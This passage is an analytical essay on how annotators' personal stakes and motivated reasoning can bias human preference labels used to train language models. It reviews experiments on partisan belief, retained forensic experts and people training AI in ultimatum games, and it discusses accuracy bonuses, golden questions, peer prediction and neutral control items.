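In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari told another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three ballot proposals, with the side chosen at random. Participants could earn a bonus if the research team found their argument more persuasive than someone else's, but the voting intentions they reported did not affect their pay. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others afterwards.

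Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal were 7.1 points more likely to vote for it than those who argued against it. Writing the argument may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted their answers to look consistent. Learning the side before reading added another 4.7 points, which suggests motivated reading because both groups had the same information by the end. About half of this extra effect developed during reading, as people's opinions moved towards the side they would have to defend. People who knew their side from the start did not remember the favourable information significantly better, but they were more likely to use it in their arguments.

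Little and Nunnari infer that arguing brings out motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. An annotator who only compares two answers is closer to the first experiment, while a teacher who has spent the year debating AI tutors in staff meetings is closer to the second. If the inference carries over to AI training, the two might label differently even if they stand to lose equally from the technology.

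People can favor the side they are assigned even when they don't have to write an argument for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) with more than 600 Americans. After a fake personality test, the researchers randomly assigned each person to "Team Spain", "Team Greece" or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They were more likely to accept statements that flattered their own team and less likely to accept those that flattered the other team.

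The researchers separately estimated how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how much persuading they needed before answering "true". Team membership shifted the second, which corresponds to a change in m in the formula for preference labels. A participant who believes she has a Spanish temperament may enjoy Spain's successes, but she learned nothing about Nobel Prizes from the personality test, so her knowledge can't easily explain the shift. The judgments were quick and nothing depended on them. Professional annotators might take more care, and the next experiment tested people with far more training.

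### Forensic experts hired by one side

In American courts, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists estimate how likely a sexual offender is to reoffend. Experts for the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than experts for the defence, even for the same offender. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that this gap could arise because experts lean towards whoever hires them, or because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way. Comparisons of teachers with non-teachers have the same ambiguity, since people choose their occupations.

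*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which lawyers did not choose the experts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced experts a two-day workshop on risk assessment in return for agreeing to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Some weeks later, each expert met a real attorney and scored offenders using the same four files. The researchers had randomly led each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence was paying.

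The 108 experts who completed the work scored the offenders on two standard instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, though not every expert showed a bias. The largest difference was d = 0.85, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer had no influence.

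The size of the difference depended on how much judgment the instrument required. According to Palo Alto University, it was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which relies on clinical inference, than on the more structured Static-99R. If annotators behave similarly, a motive should influence their responses to a question like "Which answer is more helpful?" more than their responses to a checklist of specific faults.

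Murrie and Boccaccini report that experts in follow-up surveys knew about the bias in general but often did not think they were prone to it themselves. Asking annotators whether a stake influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal which labels are motivated.

The stake is harder to identify. The experts were paid for consulting and not for a particular score, so they may have hoped for more work, felt loyal to their team or wanted to please the attorney. Some of the effect may also come from information rather than a stake. An expert who assumes that prosecutors send out only their most worrying cases has a reason to expect high risk, and an attorney's description of a file may affect how the expert reads it. The design therefore doesn't fully meet the excludability requirement, although it rules out selection by lawyers. Every expert also had a side, so the results show how far apart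 the two groups' scores were, but not which group's scores had shifted.

### When people know their choices will train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool gave people a stake in a trained system, whereas the experiments described so far gave them a stake in a judgment. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half of them supposedly from an AI. At the end they received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer, defined as $3 or less, cost them at most 15 cents.

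In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session for higher rewards. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The people who believed they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, but both groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more.

Participants who expected to face the AI later may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, because an AI that learned to make fair offers would pay them more. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference from those who expected to face the AI themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five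 experiments. Treiman, Ho and Kool also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers.

Personal consequences did matter in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, where Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval had participants divide money between themselves and someone else, and used the choices to train an algorithm that would affect later participants. Telling people about these consequences changed their behaviour only when they could themselves lose from the algorithm's later decisions. The two results don't directly conflict, because the games and the cost of being fair differ. Still, concern for strangers who will use the AI may depend more on the setting than the ultimatum games suggest.

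Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) then varied how much each person's decisions counted in the training. People chose more selfishly when many contributors shared responsibility. A preference dataset can draw on thousands of annotators, each with a tiny influence on the model, so experiments in which one person trains one AI may overstate how much ordinary annotators adjust their labels.

### Motivated or strategic

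In the ultimatum game, a sincere but motivated choice is hard to tell from a knowingly strategic one, because accepting or rejecting $2 is a decision, not a report. Someone who would normally take the $2 but rejects it to teach the AI a lesson resembles the strategic annotator. If the word "training" reminds someone of how people ought to behave, and they act on that, they are honestly answering a slightly different question.

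If the behaviour is strategic, its aim does not seem to be personal gain. The group that would never meet the AI is one sign of this, and later experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, provide another. Here the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them, and some participants knew that they would later make offers to it. A selfish participant should have accepted low offers, both to earn money at once and to teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected them anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign of intuition more than calculation. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may not have thought about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out". The habit's persistence after training also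 fits this view, since someone acting strategically would have stopped once the choices no longer taught the AI.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) offers clearer evidence of deliberate steering, from a music-listening experiment. Researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would use their listening to recommend music to them at the end. They told the others only that it would use their behaviour to study people's musical preferences. The first group changed how they listened to suit their idea of how the algorithm worked. In an accompanying survey, many users admitted to gaming their recommendations, though a sizeable share said they did not want to. Preference annotators have less chance to learn how to steer a chatbot, because they seldom see how their labels affect it, whereas listeners can notice what an algorithm plays them next.

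People also need to take in the fact that they are training something. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but did not read the explanation of how. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have been more conscientious to begin with. Either way, a dataset can mix labels from people who thought about the future model with labels from people who did not, and a developer who records only consent cannot tell which labels are which.

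### Calculating the strength of a motive

Random assignment allows a developer to separate quality from motive with two percentages. Suppose that annotators compare two answers about AI tutors, and a coin toss decides which answer would earn them a bonus if an independent panel later prefers it. When A earns the bonus, 62% of annotators choose A. When B does, 50% choose A. In the earlier notation, with m now the motive that the bonus creates,

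q + m = ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.490

q − m = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Both q and m are therefore 0.245. Without the bonus, the probability of choosing A would be 1 / (1 + e^−0.245), or about 56%. Annotators think A is slightly better, and the bonus for B is just strong enough to cancel that preference.

Estimating m precisely takes a fair number of labels. With 100 independent labels in each group, the standard error of m is about 0.14, and the result could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.06, which puts m between roughly 0.12 and 0.37. The researcher needs more labels if each annotator supplies many of them.

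The calculation also assumes that the two bonuses have equally large effects. People may find it easier to talk themselves into an answer that praises teachers than into one that dismisses them. Adding a third group with no stake in either answer would test the assumption. If 56% of that group choose A, it holds. If only 50% do, the bonus for A moved people by 0.49 and the bonus for B had no effect, so the calculation wrongly attributed part of the effect of the bonus for A to quality.

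Another error comes from combining different pairs of answers before calculating m. Suppose A is clearly better in one pair (q = 3) and clearly worse in another (q = −3), and the motive has strength m = 1 in both. Across both pairs, annotators choose A about 55% of the time when A benefits them and 45% when B does. Those percentages give an m of only 0.20, a fifth of the true value, because the motive rarely changes which answer annotators choose when one is clearly better. A developer should fit the model with a separate q for every pair, or use pairs that are close in quality.

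Even a correct calculation removes only the effect of the stake that the experimenter added. If all the annotators are teachers, the fear of losing work to AI tutors affects both groups equally, so q includes its effect. The 56% would be the teachers' preference without the bonus, which may be well above the preference they would have if their jobs were safe. A stake manipulation therefore shows how easily a stake can bias a certain kind of label, but not how much the annotators' own stakes have already biased it.

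### A stake experiment for preference labels

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned stakes to people labelling preferences for a language model, though a company may have run one privately. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

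Researchers have changed other parts of the labelling process. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training annotators, or rewording the question, makes their preferences fit the formula that a developer plans to use. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped annotators' choices, presenting the answer they had rejected as the one they preferred. Annotators failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Many of them evidently did not hold their preferences firmly, so a small stake might change their labels. But a weak preference can equally mean that the annotator doesn't care, and someone who doesn't care may not bother to favour a side.

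A direct test could start with questions on which annotators with no stake split about evenly between two answers. For each question, a coin toss assigns the annotator one of the answers, and they earn a small bonus if a panel of specialists later prefers it. The annotator sees the toss because otherwise they might wonder why someone would pay for that answer and conclude that it must be either good or weak enough to need support. A comparison group would have the same chance of a bonus, but through a lottery. All groups would then expect the same pay, so a difference between them could not come from some annotators feeling better rewarded.

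The experimenter could also vary whether the panel sees the labels. If the panel doesn't see them, an annotator gains nothing by misreporting, so a shift towards the assigned answer probably comes from wishful judgment. If the panel reads the labels before it decides, misreporting may benefit the annotator, and any additional shift measures strategic misreporting. The instructions have to make clear whether the panel will see the labels, because annotators who think it secretly sees them will act as they would if it did.

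A further check, similar to Little and Nunnari's second experiment, would vary when annotators learn their stake. Half would learn before reading which answer benefits them, and the rest would learn just before choosing. Annotators can read selectively only if they know their stake beforehand, but they can misreport on purpose even if they learn it at the end. A larger shift toward the answer that benefits them among those who knew early would suggest biased reading. An equal shift in both groups could come from deliberate misreporting or from a motive that affects only the final choice.

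This last comparison would cost the most. About 270 independent labels in each of the two bonus groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a motive as strong as the one in the worked example. The experimenter would need about 2,100 labels in each of four groups to detect that the motive is only half as strong when annotators learn the stake late. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, those four groups would cost roughly $8,400 or more, which a university laboratory could afford, although the specialists on the panel would add to the cost.

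Running the experiment with both teachers and non-teachers would help connect the artificial stake to a real one. Teachers might respond to the bonus as much as everyone else does on questions about pharmacists, yet keep choosing the sceptical answer about AI tutors even when the bonus favours the other answer. That could mean the threat to their work outweighs a few dollars, or that they know the subject well and are confident in their answer. This result would not distinguish between the two explanations, but it would show that teachers are not simply easier to sway than other people.

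### Ethical limits

Murrie and colleagues had to deceive their experts, who would have guarded against bias if they had known that someone was testing their impartiality. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received invitations to free training with professional education credits, then worked on what they believed were real cases for a public agency. A preference experiment needs much less deception. The coin toss and the bonus can be real, and the experimenter can say openly that some payments depend on a panel's decision and explain the exact hypothesis only afterwards.

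Randomizing pay is more awkward because people get different amounts for the same work, and many annotators rely on this income. The experimenter could top everyone up to the same amount afterward, but if annotators know that in advance they no longer have a stake, and if they don't, the experimenter has misled them about the bonus. The best compromise is probably a fair basic wage with a small extra payment that everyone has the same chance of winning. Annotators should also be able to refuse without losing other work. This is a particular concern when a company experiments on its own contractors, since the company, unlike Treiman and colleagues' university, may not have an ethics board to review the plan.

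The experiment deliberately produces biased labels, so the developer has to keep them out of the data that trains a product. It may also affect later labels. Treiman and colleagues' participants kept up their new behaviour after the training ended, and annotators who have spent a week hoping for answer A could carry the habit into their ordinary work. Explaining the experiment afterwards might prevent this, and the developer could check by giving some of the same annotators new pairs without a bonus.

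Some stakes are too serious to assign in an experiment. Falsely telling teachers that their labels will decide whether a school replaces them would probably produce a larger effect than a two-dollar bonus, but it would also distress them. The effects of small sums may also not predict the effects of large ones. Treiman and colleagues note that people in ultimatum games become more willing to accept unfair offers as the amounts grow, so the response to two dollars can't simply be scaled up to a salary.

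## Paying annotators to be accurate

An accuracy incentive, usually a small bonus, gives annotators a reason to prefer whichever answer is correct, whereas a stake manipulation gives them a reason to prefer one particular answer. The bonus gives annotators no information about the items, so if it narrows the gap between two groups' answers, at least part of that gap did not reflect settled beliefs.

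Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, applied this reasoning to American surveys, where supporters of the president's party often describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do. They tested whether partisans give answers that suit their party even when they "have, or could have inferred" less flattering information. That description covers both people who misreport what they know and people who may only have needed to think harder.

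### What a change in the gap can mean

Suppose a developer asks annotators whether pupils in a published trial learned as much from an AI tutor as from a teacher. The pupils did, but 73% of the annotators who are teachers and 50% of those who aren't say the pupils learned less. When the developer then offers 50 cents for a correct answer, the figure falls to 60% among teachers and stays at 50% among non-teachers.

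The same percentages could arise in three ways. Some teachers may have known the result all along and denied it out of loyalty to their profession, which survey researchers call expressive responding. The bonus gives them a financial reason to stop. Other teachers may have answered from a general impression of AI tutors and now take the trouble to read the trial's summary. This extra effort could narrow the gap even if no teacher had a motive, because careless people fall back on what they already believe, and teachers and non-teachers start with different beliefs. Or the teachers may have read the summary closely from the start but looked harder for its weak points than its strong ones. In that case the bonus has weakened a motive, because wanting to be right makes them more even-handed.

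If the teachers' figure stays at 73% despite the bonus, the result is no easier to interpret. The teachers may sincerely believe their answer, or their wish for it to be true may outweigh a 50-cent bonus. They may also know nothing about the trial and so be unable to give a better answer, even if they want the bonus. And even a sincere belief can result from earlier motivated reasoning. A teacher who has spent ten years reading critics of classroom technology will not change her mind in a minute for money, even if she chose her reading because she liked its conclusions.

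### Two experiments on partisan belief

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) showed 462 Americans 16 news headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and all came from a pool whose accuracy Democrats and Republicans had already disagreed about. Half of the participants could earn a dollar for 15 correct answers or 50 cents for 13. An answer was correct if it matched the verdict of non-partisan fact-checkers.

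The paid group got 11.0 headlines right on average and the unpaid group 10.4. The effect on partisan bias was larger. Unpaid participants accepted 1.91 more headlines that suited their own party than headlines that suited the other, and payment cut this difference to 1.31, a fall of 31%. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. Paid participants accepted 52% of these, and unpaid participants accepted 38%. Payment had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines. If it had only made participants readier to say "true", they would also have accepted more of the other party's false headlines, so the unpaid participants probably had some knowledge that they were not using.

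The second, third and fourth experiments, with 998, 921 and 983 people, gave similar results. In the second, bias fell by 27%, though that result alone narrowly missed statistical significance. The third used a sample matched to the American population and hid the names of the news outlets from some participants. The effect looked smaller without the names, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. In the fourth, some participants received no money but instead read a short text about how much people value accuracy and were told to expect feedback on their answers. This raised acceptance of the other party's true headlines by about 63% as much as payment did, but had no detectable effect on partisan bias overall.

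Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals, but that figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment made liberals more accurate too. The published effect sizes imply that the gap was 1.7 headlines when neither group was paid and about 1.3 when both were, so paying both groups closed only about a fifth of it.

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that paying people to be accurate has more effect on their judgments of news they have already heard, because many of them know the truth and need only a reason to admit it. They turned 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, which few participants would have seen, into tweet-length messages and altered half to contradict the evidence.

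In the first study, 350 crowd workers received either a flat $1.50 or the same sum plus 10 cents for each correct judgment and minus 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants on the flat fee accepted 68% of the true messages that suited their politics and 40% of those that did not. Those offered the bonus and penalty accepted 66% and 47%. For false messages, the gap narrowed from 52% versus 26% to 42% versus 25%. Overall, bias fell by 33.5%. The second study raised the bonus and the penalty to $1.50 per message for 402 new participants, and bias fell by 21.6%.

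### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two papers report similar numbers, although their titles suggest opposite results. Payment removed about 30% of the partisan gap in one set of experiments and between 22% and 34% in the first two studies of the other. Rathje and colleagues emphasise the reduction and infer that a substantial share of partisan belief reflects a lack of motivation to be accurate, while Stein and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap and infer that most partisan belief is sincere.

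Familiarity therefore explains less than Stein and colleagues expected. If people had known the truth about the headlines and nothing about the journal findings, payment should have helped much more with the headlines. The experiments also differ in their recruitment, answer keys, payment rules and measures of bias, any of which could hide a real effect of familiarity. A better test would randomly give the same people familiar and unfamiliar claims under one payment scheme.

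The size of the bonus doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either. A bonus fifteen times larger didn't reduce the gap any more, although the two studies recruited participants from different platforms. In the second study, bias cost participants an average of $7.20, or 57% of their bonus. People who knew the right answer probably wouldn't have given up that much to make a political point.

Participants who had no idea whether a message was true might still have used politics as a tiebreaker, and they would have held the resulting belief with little confidence. In their third study, with 592 people, Stein and colleagues varied the payoffs for accepting a message, while rejecting one always paid nothing. In one condition, accepting a true message earned $1.50 and accepting a false one cost 50 cents, so it paid to accept any message at least 25% likely to be true. In another, the gain and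 loss were equal, which made the threshold 50%. In the last, a true message earned 50 cents and a false one cost $1.50, which raised the threshold to 75%. If ideology were only a tiebreaker, participants in this last condition should have rejected the messages they were unsure of, and most of the bias should have disappeared.

It did not. As the threshold rose, bias on true messages was 27%, 37% and 39% lower than in the unpaid group, and bias on false messages was 36%, 25% and 44% lower. Stein and colleagues conclude that people held many of these beliefs confidently. But the strictest condition reduced bias most for both kinds of message, so people may have been breaking ties in some cases.

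Sincerity is also limited reassurance for a developer, because Stein and colleagues count people as honest even if they resolve a doubt in favour of their ideology, and a label produced that way is motivated. On the log-odds scale used for preference labels, half the difference between welcome and unwelcome true messages in the first study was 0.58 without the bonus and 0.40 with it. The bonus removed 0.18, through honesty, effort or a weaker motive. The remaining 0.40 combines ordinary prior belief with any motive that the bonus did not overcome. The motivated share of a gap can therefore be larger or smaller than the share that payment removes.

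### How much of a gap is expressive

Other experiments have tried to isolate expressive responding, with mixed results. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who said fraud decided the 2020 American election believed it. They encouraged some respondents to be honest and gave others a chance to voice related feelings separately. They also offered bets on predictions that grew out of the claim, and used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim appeared to believe it. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of the wider research, describes the evidence for insincere answers as limited and ambiguous.

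Two experiments on economic forecasts had very different results. In one, run in April and May 2025, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that were not yet out. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. A $2 bonus for the correct number reduced the gap only to 0.38, a change that could easily be due to chance. People evidently did try harder for the bonus, since they spent longer on the questions and looked up more information.

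Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found nearly the reverse for inflation alone. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and again in March 2025, with roughly half of the first group returning. Some would receive a flat $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the two parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%.

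Part of the explanation may be that the flat-fee forecasts were so extreme. After the change of president, Democrats on the flat fee expected inflation of 11.62% on average, and Republicans expected prices to fall by 2.12%. People can enter such numbers to express how they feel about the government, and paying them for accuracy gives them good reason not to. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to this kind of cheap talk. However, paying for accuracy also reduced disagreement within each party and brought forecasts closer to those of professionals, and more careful thought would have the same effects.

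A developer could separate effort from expressive responding by announcing the bonus only after annotators have read the item. The bonus can then still discourage misreporting, but it can't affect how they read. This works only once per annotator, since they will expect a bonus the next time.

Letting annotators express their feelings separately may also help, and it costs almost nothing. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, 10,614 people in the United States and Israel classified statements as fact or opinion, a task much like annotation. Partisans tend to classify statements they agree with as facts. They did so less when they could first say whether they agreed, but this did not make them better at the task. Similarly, a teacher could first record that she agrees with answer A, and then say which answer is better argued.

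### Hidden test questions

All these experiments paid for answers that matched a fact-checker's verdict, a journal finding or an official statistic. There is no comparable standard for judging two essays about AI tutors that differ in tone, emphasis and values. Developers can still reward accuracy by mixing in hidden test questions with clear answers, called golden questions, and paying annotators according to how they do on those.

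Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who chooses how much effort to make. In one version, effort enters the Bradley-Terry formula as a number θ between 0 and 1:

log-odds of choosing A = θ·(r_A − r_B)

At θ = 1 the annotator judges as in the standard model, and at θ = 0 she clicks at random. The company can't observe θ, so it uses the test questions to estimate it and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. But the annotator would rather put in less effort. When there are many test questions, a careful worker is almost certain to pass, so she can ease off until she is only just above the threshold. As a result, with n test questions, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), whereas it would fall exponentially if her effort were fixed. Going from 25 test questions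 to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

The model implies that good test questions have a clear answer and look like all the others. Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 annotators, who each chose the safer of two chatbot answers for nine prompts. They paid each annotator £1, plus 50 pence for getting both test questions right. For half of the annotators, the test questions were ordinary items on which a reward model was extremely confident. For the rest, the same items included an instruction to select a particular response. Annotators who passed the ordinary-looking tests were right on 92.2% of the remaining items, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the instructed version, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does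 not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

Nor does the model include a motive. With the earlier term added, it becomes

log-odds of choosing A = θ·q + m·s

A bonus that raises θ gives quality more weight, which helps when one answer is clearly better. It does nothing for a close pair, where q is near zero and the motive determines the choice. The test questions won't reveal the problem either, because their answers are so clear. The reward model gave the preferred response in each test pair a probability above 99.99%, which corresponds to a q of more than 9. If annotators saw the difference as clearly, a teacher whose motive of strength 1 favoured the wrong answer would get about three in 10,000 test questions wrong, instead of one. On an evenly balanced pair, the same motive would raise her chance of choosing the answer it favours from 50% to 73%, so she could collect every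 bonus and still bias the labels on close pairs.

### When the answer key has a view

Using contested questions as tests requires someone to write the answer key. Suppose that two answers about AI tutors are equally good, that 73% of teachers and 50% of other annotators choose the sceptical one, and that the developer's key marks the optimistic one as correct. Annotators guess this, and the bonus shifts everyone's log-odds by 3 towards the key. Now 12% of teachers and 5% of the others choose the sceptical answer. The gap has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 7, although the teachers' motive is as strong as before. The bonus has given all the annotators a stake in matching the developer's opinion, so their answers now mostly reflect that opinion instead of their own.

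Comparing annotators with and without the original stake can show whether a bonus is making them guess the answer key. A bonus that only weakens the teachers' motive won't change non-teachers' answers, while one that makes annotators guess the key will change both groups' answers. Rathje and colleagues considered whether their participants had merely guessed what fact-checkers would say. They think this can't explain the whole effect, because the text about accuracy had a similar though smaller effect without paying for any particular answer, and few participants reported answering against their own beliefs. Preference annotators may find it harder to separate judging accurately from guessing the key, since many already try to work out what the company wants.

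Paying annotators to agree with an expert raises the same difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula for how often an annotator and an expert agree. If careful annotators choose A with probability p and the expert does so with probability p_e, then

probability of agreement = 1/2 + 2η·(p − 1/2)·(p_e − 1/2)

where η is the share of items on which the annotator makes an effort. Suppose careful annotators choose A 73% of the time and the expert only 27%. An annotator who always makes an effort will agree with the expert 39% of the time, and one who clicks at random 50%. The developer would be paying people to be careless.

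Even with a suitable expert, the check requires many labels when the judgments are close calls. On three of the four preference datasets that the paper examines, a company would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to tell a committed annotator from one who sometimes clicks at random. The paper also compares two ways of basing pay on such a check. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the gap from the ideal result, in which the company can observe effort directly, shrinks at a rate of 1/√(n log n). With pay that rises in proportion to measured agreement, the gap shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/n. Both contracts reward effort, but a motivated annotator may already be putting in plenty of effort.

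### Paying annotators to agree with each other

Without an answer key or an expert, a developer can compare annotators with one another. The crudest scheme pays an annotator 10 cents whenever her label matches that of another annotator chosen at random. A non-teacher in a pool of mostly teachers might think B is better but expect 73% of the others to choose A. She would then expect to earn an average of 7.3 cents for choosing A and 2.7 cents for honestly choosing B. The scheme pays her to join the majority, so if a shared motive shapes the majority's labels, it can also shape the labels of people who don't have that motive.

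Peer prediction schemes are subtler. They also score people against their peers, but aim to make honest answers score best. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating language models, scoring each participant by how much their report helps to predict others' reports. A well-known variant, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, asks people to give their own answer and forecast everyone else's, then rewards answers that prove more common than forecast. Suppose annotators expect 70% to choose A and 30% to choose B, but the actual split is 60 to 40. This part of the score is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast share, so B earns +0.29 and A earns −0.15, even though most annotators chose A.

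These schemes usually guarantee only that honesty gives the best average score, and that guarantee can fail to keep annotators honest when pay is not proportional to the score. For example, if there is a bonus for passing a threshold, an annotator may prefer a strategy that lowers her average score but improves her chance of passing. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no existing scheme naturally avoids this problem without strong assumptions. They propose one that does when each judgment has two possible values, such as A or B.

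These schemes are designed to make people report what they think. That should reduce strategic and expressive labels, but a teacher who sincerely prefers A because she wants it to be true is already reporting what she thinks. Her motive can even raise her pay, because other teachers share it. Their labels therefore correlate with hers, and peer prediction treats correlation between annotators as a sign of information.

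### Asking what others would say

Another approach is to ask annotators how other people would label the item and use the forecast as the label. *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm, 2024) tested this in two experiments with a total of 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants read short statements on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and rated from 0 to 1 how far each counted as an argument, whether or not they agreed with it. They then estimated the average rating from a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

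The party gap almost vanished in participants' estimates of the average rating. In the first experiment, the two parties' median ratings differed by 0.15 for Democratic arguments and 0.14 for Republican ones, while their estimates of the average differed by 0.02 and 0.01. The second experiment asked for separate estimates for each party and combined them, and the gaps fell from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.01 in both cases. Half of the participants in the first experiment could earn a bonus for giving a narrow range that contained the true average, but the bonus made no notable difference.

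A smaller gap here is weaker evidence of reduced bias than it would be under an accuracy incentive, because annotators are answering a different question. Two people with opposite motives, such as a teacher and a software salesman, may well agree about what the public thinks even if neither has become less biased about the item itself.

The estimates were also biased. Participants exaggerated how partisan others would be, and members of both parties expected Republicans to rate Democratic arguments lower than Republicans actually did. In the first experiment, the average rating of those arguments was about 0.67, but the average estimate was about 0.58. Collecting more estimates would not correct this error, because both parties share it. Jakobsen and colleagues calculated that estimates came closer to the true average than ordinary ratings did when there were fewer than 19 annotators per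 item. Beyond that, ordinary ratings did better. If all the annotators came from one party, estimates did better up to about 40 annotators.

This makes the method attractive for preference data, where an item often has only a few labels, if the developer wants to know the average opinion. The developer also has to choose the right group for annotators to make estimates about. Teachers' estimates of what other teachers would choose will reflect the profession's shared motive, and even a perfect estimate of public opinion will reflect any public bias toward what people want to be true.

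The order of the questions may also matter. In their second experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some participants first to identify headlines that their own party would like and then to judge accuracy. These participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than participants paid only for accuracy. Their score, the number of true headlines accepted minus the number of false ones accepted, was 2.42, compared with 3.01 for the accuracy-only group. Developers who want both kinds of answer should therefore ask annotators for their own judgment first, as Jakobsen and colleagues did.

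## Neutral control items and consistency checks

Even when payment for accuracy narrows the gap between teachers and other annotators, the gap may have nothing to do with teachers' jobs. Teachers might favour sceptical answers on every subject, or prefer longer ones. Such habits would also produce a gap on a neutral control item, where annotators have no stake.

### Subtracting the ordinary gap

Suppose that teachers choose the sceptical answer about AI tutors 70% of the time and other annotators 50%. The developer also asks both groups whether AI can replace pharmacists, and here 55% of teachers and 50% of the others choose the sceptical answer. In log-odds, the gaps are

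AI tutors: ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.85

pharmacists: ln(0.55 / 0.45) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.20

and the difference between them is 0.65. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The 0.20 estimates how far teachers lean towards scepticism when their own jobs are safe, and the 0.65 is the part of the gap that this lean doesn't explain.

Subtracting percentages instead can be misleading. If 90% of other annotators had chosen the sceptical answer about pharmacists, the same lean of 0.20 would have raised the teachers' figure to only 91.7%, and the difference of 1.7 percentage points would have looked negligible.

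The control item also adds random error, because the result now depends on four percentages instead of two. With 500 independent labels for each percentage, the standard error is about 0.18, which puts the remainder between roughly 0.3 and 1.0. With 100 labels for each, the standard error is about 0.41, and the whole remainder could be due to chance.

The subtraction removes any habit that adds the same amount on both items, such as general leniency. It also removes a taste for long answers if the sceptical answer is longer by the same margin in both pairs. Carelessness is harder to remove because it pulls labels towards an even split. If the sceptical answer about AI tutors is the worse one, careful annotators might choose it only 30% of the time, while teachers who click at random choose it 50% of the time. That produces a log-odds gap of 0.85 without any motive. A neutral pair of equally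 good answers would not reveal the problem, since careful and careless annotators would both split evenly on it, so the neutral pair has to be as lopsided as the contested one. In the main example, other annotators split evenly on both items, so random clicking can't explain why 70% of teachers chose the sceptical answer.

### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known experiment with a neutral item is Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some people the study was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. For others it was about whether a new cream cured skin rashes. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the numbers for one version of the gun table:

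| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
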